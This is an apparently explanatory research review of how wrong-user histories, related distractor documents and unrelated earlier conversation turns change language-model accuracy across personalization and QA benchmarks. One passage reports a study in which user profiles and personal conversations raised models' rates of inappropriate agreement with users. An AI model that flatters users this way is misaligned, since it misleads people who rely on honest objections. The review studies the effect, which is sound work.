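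In another experiment, they trained the system with a similar author's history in place of each author's own, always using the same substitute for the same author. Accuracy was 0.789, against 0.794 for training with the authors' own histories. When they gave this system the authors' own histories, accuracy fell to 0.761. The system may have used the substitute history to identify the author, or it may have learned what to expect from the substitute's subjects. The experiment can't distinguish between the two, but either way the system had no inherent preference for the author's own articles.

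### The same histories as plain text

Romanova and colleagues also put the articles directly into the prompt of the unmodified Qwen model, as an ordinary chatbot would receive them. On the news task, accuracy was 0.6617 with the user's own history, 0.6386 with a similar user's, 0.6069 with none and 0.5832 with a random user's. The order is the same as before when hidden history is the baseline. Compared with no history, a similar user's history raised accuracy by 3.2 percentage points and a random user's lowered it by 2.4.

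This result is more relevant to ordinary chat use, and the harm is less than half as large as in the trained system. One likely reason is that the trained system had learned to rely on its histories. A smaller, fully trained version also scored 7.6 points lower with random histories than with hidden history, but one with much shorter training showed almost no penalty from any replacement.

The 2.4-point loss corresponds to 38 of the 1,605 articles. Romanova and colleagues don't report a confidence interval for it or how many individual answers changed. If the stranger's history changed a fifth of the answers, or 321, the standard error of the net change would be about √321 ≈ 18 answers. A loss of 38 would then be roughly two standard errors from zero, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

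Plain-text histories did more damage on two other LaMP tasks, where even the right person's history hurt performance. When the model wrote titles for scholarly papers, the author's own past papers lowered ROUGE-1 from 0.353 to 0.188. In product rating, the user's own reviews had done harm mostly through format failures, and a random user's reviews raised the mean absolute error further, from 1.032 to 1.574. Neither a wrong owner nor a wrong topic can explain the losses from the user's own history. If the test had included only strangers' histories, researchers could easily have attributed the whole loss to the wrong person, when long or confusing prompts caused part of it.

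### Tasks where a swap changes little

With trained components, the remaining LaMP tasks show none of the large losses found on news. Each of the first four rows below is an average over two or three training runs. The movie-tagging row comes from a single pilot run on users who were not in the training data. Lower mean absolute error is better.

| Task | Measure | Own history | Hidden history | Random user's history |
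|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation | Accuracy | 0.6707 | 0.6757 | 0.6700 |
| Rating a product | Mean absolute error | 0.436 | 0.447 | 0.446 |
| Writing a news headline | ROUGE-1 | 0.1923 | 0.1886 | 0.1859 |
| Writing a scholarly title | ROUGE-1 | 0.5008 | 0.4966 | 0.5006 |
| Tagging a movie | Accuracy | 0.5000 | 0.4509 | 0.4957 |

On the first four tasks, the differences are about as large as the variation between training runs. The system gained little or nothing from the right history, so it may have learned to give histories little weight, which would also protect it from the wrong ones. A different model or training method might have made better use of personal information, so these results don't show that it is useless for such tasks.

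Movie tagging is an exception to the idea that a stranger's history does harm. Out of 692 requests, the system was right on 346 with the user's own history, 343 with a random user's history, and only 312 with the history hidden. Other people's tagged movies probably help by showing how the tags are used, much as a random Reddit thread may have shown the models in PersonaConvBench how votes work. The movie results don't include a model trained without history, which would be a fairer baseline. On news, such a model scored 2.6 points higher than the hidden-history condition. The right correction for movies is unknown, but one of that size would leave a random history about 2 points ahead.

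Tan, Zeng and colleagues had earlier found that random history barely lowered scores even on the news task (*Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, 2024). Their Llama 2 model scored 0.787 with no history, 0.785 with a random item from the pool of all users' histories, and between 0.820 and 0.832 with relevant items from the user's own history. Perhaps these results differ from those of Romanova and colleagues because the model and training were different, or because six articles by one stranger suggest a consistent but false pattern that a single random item does not.

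Tan and colleagues also tested history from the right person on the wrong topic. They limited each user's history to the 100 items least similar to the request and retrieved from those. Scores mostly returned to around the no-history level, so off-topic history lost most of its value but did no clear harm. ROUGE-1 for scholarly titles was 0.476 without history and 0.475 with off-topic history. For paraphrased tweets it rose from 0.527 to 0.543, possibly because a person's style carries over between subjects. Citation accuracy fell from 0.659 to 0.626, a difference of only four questions out of 123.

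### When relevant items from other people still hurt

If only topic mattered, a stranger's item on the right subject should be about as good as the user's own. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested something close to this on six LaMP tasks in *Understanding the Role of User Profile*. They searched other users' histories for the item most relevant to the request and added it to the prompt. They trained a small model, Flan-T5-base, separately for each kind of history and compared the results with using no history.

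The relevant items from other users improved Flan-T5's movie tagging and scholarly titles but made it worse at choosing citations, rating products, writing headlines and paraphrasing tweets. With an untrained Llama 2 model, they helped with citations and scholarly titles but lowered performance on most of the other tasks. Scholarly titles were the only task on which both models improved. On most tasks, Flan-T5 did better with a random item from the user's own history than with a relevant item from someone else's. Wu and colleagues concluded that personal information matters more than similarity to the request.

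The comparison favoured the user's own items, which may explain why this result appears to contradict the news results. Wu and colleagues searched a random sample of everyone's items, equal in size to an average user's history, which is about 90 papers for citations. A researcher's own 90 papers will probably include several close to their next one, while 90 papers from all authors may include none. The strangers' "relevant" items were therefore probably further off topic than the user's own, and even a random item from the user's history would often have been closer to the right field.

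The tasks also differ in how much the answer depends on the person. A news article belongs in the same category whoever wrote it, so another author's article on the same topic is a good guide. But two customers can write similar reviews and give different numbers of stars, and two people can express the same thought in very different tweets. A stranger's review or tweet on the right topic may therefore mislead the model, because it shows someone else's judgement or style. This is a plausible explanation for the losses on ratings and tweets, though Wu and colleagues did not test it.

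Each history item pairs something the user received, such as a movie description, with the user's response, such as a tag. In tests, keeping only the responses worked about as well as keeping whole items for headlines, and better for movie tags and scholarly titles. Keeping only the descriptions or articles made performance noticeably worse. This resembles the result with bare category names on the news task. But person and topic are hard to separate here, because a list of someone's past tags reveals both which movies they watch and how they describe them.

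Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Less Is Personal*, matched the replacements more carefully. They took items from other users that resembled the original in subject, relevance to the request, length and, where available, date, without looking at the user's response. Their measure was how much the history raised the log-probability that a fixed model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned to each token of the correct answer, compared with no history:

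| History | Gain over no history, per token |
|---|---|
| User's own | +0.041 |
| Matched item from another user substituted | +0.024 |
| Random item from another user substituted | +0.012 |
| Entire history from another user | +0.005 |

Replacing a user's item with a well-matched one from another user lowered the average probability of the correct answer by 0.017, and using an unmatched item lowered it by a further 0.012. Across these six tasks, the owner seems to have mattered at least as much as the topic. Even a complete swap left the average slightly above the no-history result, so using the wrong user's history removed a benefit rather than causing harm in the strict sense. The figures need some caution because Liu and colleagues could find good matches for only 87.5 percent of the items, and a higher probability for the correct answer doesn't always lead the model to give it. An average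 difference near zero could also hide gains on some tasks and losses on others.

A personal history can make a model more likely to agree with a user when it shouldn't, whether or not the history is that user's own. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 3,298 messages designed to tempt them into agreeing when they should have objected or added a qualification. Placing a profile of the right user just before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation that revealed someone's personality and circumstances also raised the rate, even when it came from a different invented user. Long impersonal analysis lowered it slightly, so length alone was not the cause. The mismatched conversation seems to have done harm because it was personal, though the harm was poor judgement rather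 than wrong answers on a test.

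## Is a near match worse than a complete mismatch?

If a stranger's history does harm because it doesn't apply to the user, a similar person's history should do less harm, since more of it applies. The news experiment fits this expectation: a similar author's articles reduced accuracy by about a third as much as a random author's did. But a near match could also do more harm, because a model might make little use of a history that has nothing to do with the request and rely heavily on one that seems to fit. Similarly, a doctor treating an adult will soon notice that they have the wrong patient's file if it describes a child, but may act on it if it describes another adult with the same complaint.

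Both ideas can be true at once. Suppose a model follows the history in a share r of requests, and following it spoils the answer in a share m of those. The share of spoiled answers is then

loss = r × m.

Greater similarity raises r and lowers m, so their product can rise or fall. With invented numbers, a very different person's history might spoil 0.1 × 0.8 = 8 percent of answers, a fairly similar person's 0.6 × 0.3 = 18 percent, and a nearly identical person's 0.9 × 0.05 = 4.5 percent. Whether the harm peaks between the two extremes, and at what level of similarity, depends on the task and the system.

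### Predicting which reply will change someone's mind

The main evidence that a near match can be worse comes from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. An author who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". *PRIME* (Zhang, Beauchamp and Wang, 2025) uses these deltas to test personalization. The model is given a new post and ten replies, one of which earned a delta, and ranks the three it predicts are most likely to persuade that author. The test has 133 posts from 2023 and 2024 by 41 authors. The histories are 7,514 conversations from 2013 to 2022.

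Zhang and colleagues built a system called PRIME, which supplies most of the history through the model's weights. They trained a separate LoRA, a small set of adjustments to the weights, on each author's past choices. They then trained the model to write a summary of the author's views and reason from it before answering.

In the replacement experiment, they swapped both the summary and the LoRA for those of another author. They ranked the other 40 authors by how closely their posts resembled the original author's, and compared four levels:

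- the most similar author
- the third and fifth most similar, averaged
- the tenth and twentieth most similar, averaged
- the least similar and tenth least similar, averaged.

The score is the average of four ranking measures, and random guessing would score about 20. Llama 3.1 8B scored 26.6 without personalization and 34.1 with the author's own profile. Qwen2.5 7B scored 27.9 without personalization and 32.3 with the profile.

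Every replacement lowered both models' scores compared with the author's own profile. The loss was largest when the other author was similar, and it shrank as the authors became less alike. Zhang and colleagues present the replacement scores only in charts, but they write that the models still performed better with a very different author's profile than with no personalization. They do not say in the text whether similar authors' profiles pushed the scores below that baseline or only removed some of the benefit.

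### Confidently applying the wrong preferences

Zhang and colleagues attribute the result to the system learning which arguments a person finds convincing, which can differ between two people who write about the same subjects. One author in the test had argued that gun ownership has little to do with gun homicides, and gave a delta to a reply that exposed flaws in the data. Another person who posts about guns might be more persuaded by a story from an emergency ward. If the model were given that person's profile for the first author's post, the profile would seem relevant but would steer the model towards the wrong reply. A profile built from posts about films or diets would give the model little to apply, so it would rely on what it has learned about good arguments in general.

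This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. A LoRA remains part of the weights whatever the post is about, so the model can't ignore it. Its adjustments may have less effect on unfamiliar subjects, but Zhang and colleagues don't report how much each replacement changed the model's answers. A dissimilar author's profile could also beat the baseline because every LoRA was trained on the same task and may encode something about persuasive replies in general. That wouldn't explain why similar authors' profiles did worse than dissimilar ones.

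The baseline is also lower than it would be on an ordinary sample of posts. Zhang and colleagues started with 327 posts and removed 194 that Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B could often answer without any history, in order to keep those that require knowledge of the author. The replacement experiment used the same two models, so their unpersonalized versions were already known to do badly on the remaining posts. Almost any change to the models might have raised their scores, and a wrong profile that beats this baseline may not beat the baseline on unselected posts.

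The sample is also small. With the author's own profile, the share of posts with the right reply in the top three rose by 9.0 percentage points for Llama and 6.1 for Qwen, or about 12 and 8 of the 133 posts. The differences among the four levels of replacement must therefore come from a handful of posts, often including several by the same author. Zhang and colleagues averaged ten runs, which reduces the effect of randomness in the models' output but doesn't add posts or authors.

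### Why news articles gave the opposite result

The two experiments differ in several ways at once:

| | News categories | Change My View |
|---|---|---|
| What determines the right answer | Mostly the article's subject | Which arguments persuade this author |
| What the researchers replaced | Six articles, read by components that all users share | A summary and weights trained on one author |
| Test size | 1,605 articles, 323 authors | 133 posts, 41 authors |
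| More harmful replacement | Random author | Similar author |

The difference in task seems the most likely explanation. Both teams measured similarity from what people had written, which mostly reflects the subjects they write about. That is usually enough for sorting news, but on Change My View two authors can score as similar and be persuaded by entirely different things. In the formula, similarity raises r on both tasks but lowers m only on the news task. If Zhang and colleagues had matched authors by the kinds of replies they rewarded, near matches might have done much less harm.

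The results could also differ because the two systems replace different things. The news system was trained on hundreds of authors to use whatever history it receives. Each LoRA in PRIME was trained to reproduce one person's choices, so swapping it changes how the model evaluates replies as well as the information it has about the author. With only 41 authors, the pattern on Change My View could also be partly or wholly due to chance, and if it is wholly chance, there is no disagreement to explain. Testing one system on both tasks with the same four levels of replacement would separate these possibilities.

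### Related documents and random ones

Researchers have compared near misses with complete misses more often in document search than in conversation history. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program searches a collection for passages that might answer a question and puts them in the prompt. Some passages will be on the right subject but lack the answer.

In *The Power of Noise* (2024), Cuconasu and colleagues found that such related passages lowered accuracy, while random ones could raise it by up to about 35 percent. The gain from random passages attracted attention because it suggested that developers might add irrelevant text on purpose. But *The Powerless Noise* (2026) rechecked the gain and found that it vanished for several modern instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests) and weakened substantially for Llama 3. The paper attributes the original gain largely to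 how the earlier experiments ran the models, for instance by giving a chat model plain text without the dialogue format it was trained on.

A more recent study also found that related documents do harm, although the effect was small. In *MUDDLE*, Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026) asked models 270 questions about long documents such as research papers and financial reports. They gave each model the document containing the answer, either alone or with two or four others. The extra documents were either on the same topic or collected for other questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

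| Model | Source alone | Two related | Two random | Four related | Four random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 76.3 | 73.7 | 76.7 | 70.7 | 74.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.3 | 71.1 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 71.1 |
| Grok 4.3 | 74.4 | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.2 | 70.7 |

Two related documents lowered GPT-5 mini's score by 3.0 points (8 questions) more than two random ones did, and four related documents lowered it by 4.1 points (11 questions) more than four random ones. Pooling the two sizes gives p = 0.016. The other two models showed no consistent difference, each doing worse with related documents at one size and with random documents at the other. The related sets were also longer, by about 11 percent with two documents and 6 percent with four, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of topic from that of length.

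Sharing a topic may not be what makes a passage distracting. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, told models to decline to answer if a passage didn't contain the answer, and then measured how likely they were to answer anyway:

distracting effect = 1 − P(model declines | question, passage).

Amiraz and colleagues found that irrelevant passages that a search program ranked highly were more distracting than those it ranked lower, which fits the idea that near misses are worse. But when they had a language model write four kinds of misleading passages, the ones that only discussed a related topic were the least distracting. The most distracting, on average, were those that presented a wrong answer as uncertain.

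One of their questions asks which film features the song "On the Road Again". The correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*, and the prompt included a passage that named it. When they added a passage about other Willie Nelson songs in films, the small model Falcon-3-3B still answered correctly. When they added one that mentioned *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception, the model gave that film as its answer.

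Across seven models, a passage with a distracting effect above 0.8 lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, even though the correct passage was also in the prompt. A passage with an effect below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5 points. So the harm seems to come from text that offers a plausible wrong answer. Passages on the right topic are more likely to offer one, but many don't.

A similar author's profile on Change My View may work in the same way, by leading the model to a particular wrong reply. But conversation history differs from documents in several ways. In these tests the correct document was still in the prompt, so the model could have found the answer by choosing the right source. When researchers replace a user's history, the correct history is no longer there to choose. Luo and colleagues also told the models to answer only from the documents, whereas a chatbot usually receives history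 as background about the user and may not need it. Finally, another person's preferences can be right for one request and wrong for the next, whereas a document either contains the answer or doesn't.

### Matched and mismatched identities

A study by Bhattacharjee and colleagues gives some evidence that models use personal information more when it fits the request. They wrote messages that tempt a model to agree when it shouldn't. Each message was written for a particular invented user, so they could put either that user's profile or someone else's before it. They also tested conversations of 32,000 tokens. The table shows the change in the rate of inappropriate agreement compared with the message alone, averaged over 14 models.

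| What came before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matched profile | +6.97 |
| Mismatched profile | Little change |
| Impersonal conversation about maths, science and coding | −1.45 |
| Personal conversation, from the same user or another | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Matched profile, then impersonal conversation | +2.42 |
| Matched profile, then the same user's conversation | +3.53 |

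The profile did the most damage when it belonged to the user and almost none when it belonged to someone else. We would expect this if r rises with fit, because a model can more easily flatter a user whose profile explains the message. The effect ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini, and it shrank when a long conversation separated the profile from the message.

Conversations followed a different pattern, with another user's conversation doing at least as much harm as the user's own. The last row and the 1.82 points that Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute to the profile in that condition imply that the user's own conversation alone raised agreement by about 1.7 points, which is at the low end of the range for personal conversations. One possible reason is that a paragraph stating someone's job and beliefs is easy to recognize as irrelevant, while a long personal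 exchange sets a friendly tone no matter who took part in it.

These results can't show whether a near match is worse than a distant one, because the researchers did not grade the mismatched users by similarity. They also measured only the rate of inappropriate agreement. A mismatched user's profile that leaves this rate unchanged could still lead the model to recommend the wrong restaurant or explain something at the wrong level.

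### When other people's history helps

A new user has too little history for a system to learn much from it alone. Other people's history can make up for this, as long as what the system takes from it is general enough to apply to the new user.

Zhang and colleagues compared PRIME, which uses only the target user's history, with Tan and colleagues' system, which first trains on many other users and then on the target. Zhang and colleagues estimate that Tan's system used 100 times as much data. The results below are for five LaMP tasks. Lower is better for rating error.

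| Task | No personalization | PRIME | Tan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a citation, accuracy | 0.447 | 0.545 | 0.797 |
| Tagging a movie, accuracy | 0.336 | 0.543 | 0.648 |
| Rating a product, mean absolute error | 0.313 | 0.223 | 0.143 |
| Writing a headline, ROUGE-1 | 0.124 | 0.188 | 0.194 |
| Writing a scholarly title, ROUGE-1 | 0.448 | 0.473 | 0.525 |

The system with access to other users' data did better on all five tasks, even though it used an older language model, Llama 2 7B, while the systems in the other two columns used Llama 3.1 8B. Much of its advantage may have come from learning the tasks themselves. The citation task offers two choices, so the unpersonalized model's 44.7 percent is below the 50 percent expected from guessing, and other people's examples could raise that score without providing any information about the user. Zhang and colleagues also object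 that training on other users' histories could expose private data.

*Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026) introduces LINEUP, a more selective system that learns a bank of reusable patterns from many users instead of looking up the most similar user and copying that person's history. For a new user, LINEUP uses whatever history is available to select the patterns that seem relevant, then learns a very small correction for that individual.

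On news categorization for new users with one past item each, LINEUP had an accuracy of 0.806, against 0.793 for Tan and colleagues' system. Its macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores of all categories so that rare ones count as much as common ones, was 0.560 against 0.536. With the users' full histories, LINEUP's macro-F1 rose to 0.621, so patterns borrowed from other people did not fully replace the new users' own histories. Both systems are personalized, so the comparison doesn't show how much borrowing improves on using no history.

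LINEUP avoids replacing the user's preferences entirely with those of a single neighbour, the swap that did the most damage on Change My View. Instead, it uses the user's own record, however short, to determine which of the shared patterns apply. The risk of a near match remains if one past item points to the wrong patterns, as it might for a political reporter whose only recorded article is a restaurant review.

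## Does changing the subject during a conversation hurt the next answer?

Most of the irrelevant histories in the previous sections belonged to someone other than the user. A user's own conversation can also become irrelevant when they change the subject. For example, someone might ask a chatbot to summarize six news articles and then paste in an algebra problem while the summaries are still in the input.

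This example is a task switch, a change from one kind of task to another. A user can also change the topic but keep the task, such as by moving from multiple-choice questions about law to ones about physics. Unrelated conversation usually lowers accuracy on hard questions. On one graduate-level science test, accuracy fell by an average of 4 to 9 percentage points, depending on the experiment. Changing the topic within the same task seems to matter much less, provided the instructions are close to the question.

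### Algebra after six summaries

Gupta and colleagues appear to have been the first to formally define a task switch and measure its effect. They used five datasets: news articles to summarize, questions about tweets, film reviews to label as positive or negative, and multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and on human ageing. The earlier turns all came from one dataset and the final request from another. They used correct answers as the earlier replies, so a model's own mistakes couldn't carry over. The baseline was the same request with no history.

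The table shows the percentage change in accuracy on algebra questions after six earlier turns. In the first row, the earlier turns were also about algebra, so the subject did not change.

| Earlier turns | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | +16.19 ± 5.51 | +0.26 ± 3.12 | −1.41 ± 14.93 | +32.91 ± 12.08 |
| Summaries | −10.37 ± 11.34 | −7.55 ± 4.54 | −19.33 ± 1.17 | −22.56 ± 7.32 |
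| Film reviews | +1.77 ± 3.81 | −9.21 ± 3.08 | −13.07 ± 4.56 | +12.24 ± 5.58 |
| Tweets | −14.14 ± 11.87 | −7.55 ± 2.65 | −12.28 ± 4.44 | −8.48 ± 5.95 |

Most of the switches lowered accuracy, but the reported percentages are relative changes on a test of only 99 questions. With no history, GPT-4 answered 58 correctly, GPT-3.5 31, Llama 2 28 and Mistral 21. Mistral's 22.56 percent drop is about five questions, its 12.24 percent gain is two or three, and GPT-4's 7.55 percent drop is about four. The ± figures appear to show variation between runs with different random histories, and they don't include the uncertainty from having so few questions.

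Each of the 99 questions has four options, so guessing would get about 25 right. Without any history, Mistral did worse than that, and Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 did only slightly better. Two rounds of guessing would typically differ by about five correct answers, which is as large as Mistral's loss. GPT-4's result is more informative because its baseline was well above guessing. But in an appendix's results for the same conversation length, six summaries left GPT-4's score unchanged. The percentages there also imply that GPT-4 got 58, 59 or 61 questions right without history in different comparisons, so its baseline varied by almost as much as the effect.

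The same appendix covers the other datasets, and across all of them a task switch was about as likely to help as to hurt. Of 58 combinations of model and switch, the score rose in 29, fell in 27 and stayed the same in two. GPT-3.5's score fell in 11 of its 15 combinations, while GPT-4's rose in 9 of 14. The largest gain was on questions about tweets, where GPT-4's METEOR score rose by 25.58 percent after a series of film reviews. The replies in that history were one-word labels, which probably led GPT-4 to answer more briefly and so match the short reference answers better.

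The clearest loss was on film reviews, where the test set has about 1,070 items. After six algebra turns, Llama 2's accuracy fell by 5.33 ± 0.22 percent, meaning it got about 50 fewer reviews right. Some of this loss may come from replies in the wrong format, since Llama 2 was one of two models that made more formatting errors on film reviews after the subject changed.

Gupta and colleagues tried to find out which task switches do the most damage. The average length of the earlier replies didn't predict the loss, and the distance between the tasks, as ranked by four chatbots, predicted it poorly. When they replaced the task history with random exchanges that the models had generated themselves, scores on film reviews didn't change, but algebra scores did, especially for Llama 2. They conclude that the losses come mainly from the change of task and not from unrelated text as such, but the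 algebra result only partly supports that conclusion.

### Measuring how far the answer moves

Accuracy requires an answer key, which a company doesn't have for its users' conversations. Gupta and colleagues therefore proposed a measure of sensitivity that needs only the model's own probabilities. Let r* be the reply that the model gives to request u with no history, and let h be the history. Then

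sensitivity = average of ln [P(r* | u) / P(r* | u, h)].

If the model gives r* a probability of 0.6 without the history and 0.3 with it, the ratio is 2 and the sensitivity is ln 2, or about 0.69. Zero means the history made no difference to the probability of that reply, and a negative value means the history made the model more confident in its original reply.

Sensitivity can be high when accuracy hasn't dropped and low when it has. In the example, r* may still be the most likely reply at 0.3 if the remaining probability is spread over many alternatives, so the answer doesn't change. If r* was wrong, a fall in its probability may be an improvement. But suppose r* is correct and its probability falls from 0.40 to 0.38, while that of a wrong reply rises from 0.35 to 0.50. The sensitivity is only 0.05, but the model now gives the wrong answer.

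When six algebra turns preceded another algebra question, Llama 2's sensitivity was 31.51, which means that its original reply typically became about 50 trillion times less likely. Yet its average accuracy changed by only 1.41 percent. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens, so a change in wording can reduce it enormously. If a model stopped explaining its choice and gave only the letter, its sensitivity would be very high even if the letter stayed the same. Sensitivity is therefore a better measure of whether history has changed a reply than of whether it has made the reply worse. Gupta and colleagues could calculate it only for Llama 2 and Mistral, because they didn't have the necessary access to the GPT models.

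### Science questions after unrelated conversation

Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) used a harder test and much longer histories in *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*. The final request was always a question from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It followed one of three histories: real chats between people and older chatbots, science exam questions with their answers, or exam questions with their answers in subjects such as law, history and philosophy. They tested total input lengths of about 4,000, 16,000, 32,000 and 64,000 tokens and ran each condition three times.

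With the chats, the instructions on how to answer came in the final message. With the exam questions, Hankache and colleagues put the instructions either only at the top of the conversation or both there and just before the final question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the four lengths.

| Model | No history | Chats | Science, instructions repeated | Other subjects, instructions repeated | Science, instructions at top only | Other subjects, instructions at top only |
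|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5 | 35.1 | 35.3 | 36.6 | 35.6 | 33.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 41.2 | 37.7 | 39.1 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 19.8 |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6 | 42.3 | 47.2 | 44.3 | 33.7 | 19.4 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5 | 50.4 | 54.5 | 52.6 | 48.4 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 45.6 | 49.2 | 51.2 | 43.8 | 39.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1 | 40.2 | 39.7 | 42.0 | 29.9 | 23.5 |
| Average | 46.2 | 41.9 | 44.2 | 44.3 | 38.1 | 30.4 |

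The largest losses are in the last column. Gemini Flash fell from 47.6 percent to 12.8 percent with 64,000 tokens, which is the 73 percent drop reported in the paper's abstract. Random guessing would score 25 percent, so ignorance alone can't explain a score of 12.8. Hankache and colleagues read the replies and found that the main problem was format. Models often chose an option but wrote it in a way that the scoring program couldn't read. Repeating the instructions before the final question removed most of the loss.

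When the instructions were repeated, the topic of the earlier questions made almost no difference on average. Earlier science questions lowered accuracy by 2.1 percentage points, and questions from other subjects lowered it by 1.9. Gemini Flash did better after science questions and GPT-4o mini did better after other subjects, but these differences of two or three points amount to about five questions.

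The chats lowered accuracy more, by 4.3 points on average. Across six models and four history lengths, accuracy was below the baseline in 22 cases and equal to it in the other two. For most models, the drop appeared with the shortest history and grew little with longer ones. This suggests that a change of task does more harm than a change of topic, because the exam questions were at least the same kind of task as the final question. But two other differences may have contributed to the gap. The chats contained replies from weaker chatbots, and the models saw the instructions only once in that condition instead of twice.

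### Have newer models solved the problem?

The models that Hankache and colleagues tested answered at most about half of the questions correctly. Later reasoning models, which write out their working at length before answering, do far better on GPQA Diamond but still lose accuracy when given an unrelated conversation. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added random conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT, to eleven existing tests. The table shows scores on GPQA Diamond and on a simulated customer service job for a shop, where the model has to use software tools.

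| Model | GPQA, no history | GPQA, random chat | Shop, no history | Shop, random chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 72.0 | 74.8 | 40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0 | 72.3 | 66.9 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 81.6 | 76.7 | 63.9 | 36.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2 | 65.9 | 67.8 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 71.0 | 64.3 | 53.9 | 41.7 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 66.7 | 59.6 | 48.7 | 41.7 |
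| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.0 | 17.3 | 10.2 | 6.1 |

The average loss on GPQA Diamond was 9.0 points, about twice what Hankache and colleagues found with chats. All seven models scored lower on all eleven tests, so chance can't explain the pattern. Lee and colleagues removed items whose added text might have helped with the problem, but these were only 2.7 percent of the total, too few to account for losses this large. Scores fell most on the shop task, perhaps because the model has to keep track of a customer's request over many steps, which gives text from another conversation more chances to interfere.

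These models date from 2025 and already have successors, whose losses may differ. The results show that a model with high accuracy without history can still lose accuracy when the subject changes. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy without history on GPQA Diamond but lost 12.4 points, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 4.9.

In *Multimodal Task Interference*, Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura (2026) extended the task switch to images. They tested four models on three text-only datasets and three with images. Scores on image tasks were 19 to 43 percent lower after five text-only turns than after five turns of the same image task. Switching from images to text lowered scores by 1 to 8 percent. Switching between tasks that required reasoning and tasks that didn't made no clear difference.

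Kawarada and colleagues used a history from the same task as their baseline, rather than an empty history. This keeps the length of the conversation roughly constant, which is reasonable for comparing switches with each other, but the resulting figures combine the loss of helpful history with any harm from the switch itself. In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, earlier questions about tweets raised GPT-4's score on further tweet questions by 35.80 percent. Losing that benefit would appear as a 26 percent drop even if the switch did no harm.

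One possible reason for the losses is that models fail to notice when the subject changes. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Continuity* by joining the openings of unrelated conversations. At each user message, ten models had to say whether the user was continuing or changing the subject, and list the earlier turns that were still relevant. The correct list is empty when the subject changes, so the over-carry rate is the share of subject changes at which a model listed at least one earlier turn.

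In conversations made up of factual questions, the over-carry rate, or how often a model still listed old turns as relevant after the subject changed, was 0.2 percent for GPT-4o, 0.3 percent for the reasoning model o3, 45 percent for GPT-4o mini and 88 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. In personal chat, where subject changes are less obvious, the rate rose to 31 percent for o3 and 100 percent for GPT-4o mini, even though GPT-4o mini recognized most of the changes. Announcing the change with a phrase usually helped, and changes later in the conversation were harder to detect.

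Sinha and colleagues didn't measure answer quality. Listing an old turn as relevant doesn't necessarily make a model's answer worse, and a model that lists none may still be affected by the text in its input. GPT-4o had an almost perfect over-carry rate on factual questions, yet it lost about 7 points on GPQA Diamond after unrelated chats. The two experiments used different conversations, but the contrast suggests that knowing which turns are irrelevant isn't enough to keep them from affecting the answer.

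### How much history do real conversations need?

In all these experiments, the researchers knew that the earlier turns were useless because they had put them there. In ordinary use, some requests depend on the conversation and others don't. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from WildChat and ShareLM, a similar collection that users had donated. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered each user message from the second onward with five different amounts of context:

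- the full history
- all the user's messages, with each earlier reply cut down to one sentence
- the most recent exchange only
- all the user's messages, with a placeholder in place of each earlier reply
- no history.

GPT-5 then compared each reply with the one written from the full history, judging which was better overall and which stayed closer to the conversation. One of the researchers checked 80 of these judgements and agreed with more than 90 percent. The table shows how many of the four models did comparably well with the reduced context. Huang and colleagues counted the reduced context as comparable if it did at least as well as the full history statistically or lost by only a small margin.

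| Context | Overall quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| One-sentence summaries of replies | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Most recent exchange | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| No history | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

Deleting the entire conversation history made the replies substantially worse on average. But GPT-5 classified 36.4 percent of the later user messages as self-contained, meaning a model could answer them without the history, such as "Describe an unmade Christopher Nolan film". The rest were follow-ups. Some gave concrete feedback, such as a request to use Python instead of Java, and others gave none, such as "Reflect on your response".

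The two findings are compatible because the average mixes both kinds of message. Suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the history raises quality by 5 points on self-contained messages and lowers it by 40 on the rest. The average change is then

0.364 × 5 − 0.636 × 40 ≈ −24 points.

An average loss this large would hide a benefit for more than a third of messages, but it is less clear whether that benefit exists. Huang and colleagues found similar quality for self-contained messages with and without the model's earlier replies, but they kept the user's own earlier messages in both cases. They don't give separate results for self-contained messages with no history. They also trained a small classifier to decide when to leave out earlier replies. Their findings support removing history selectively, but don't show that removing all of it is best, even when the user asks something new.

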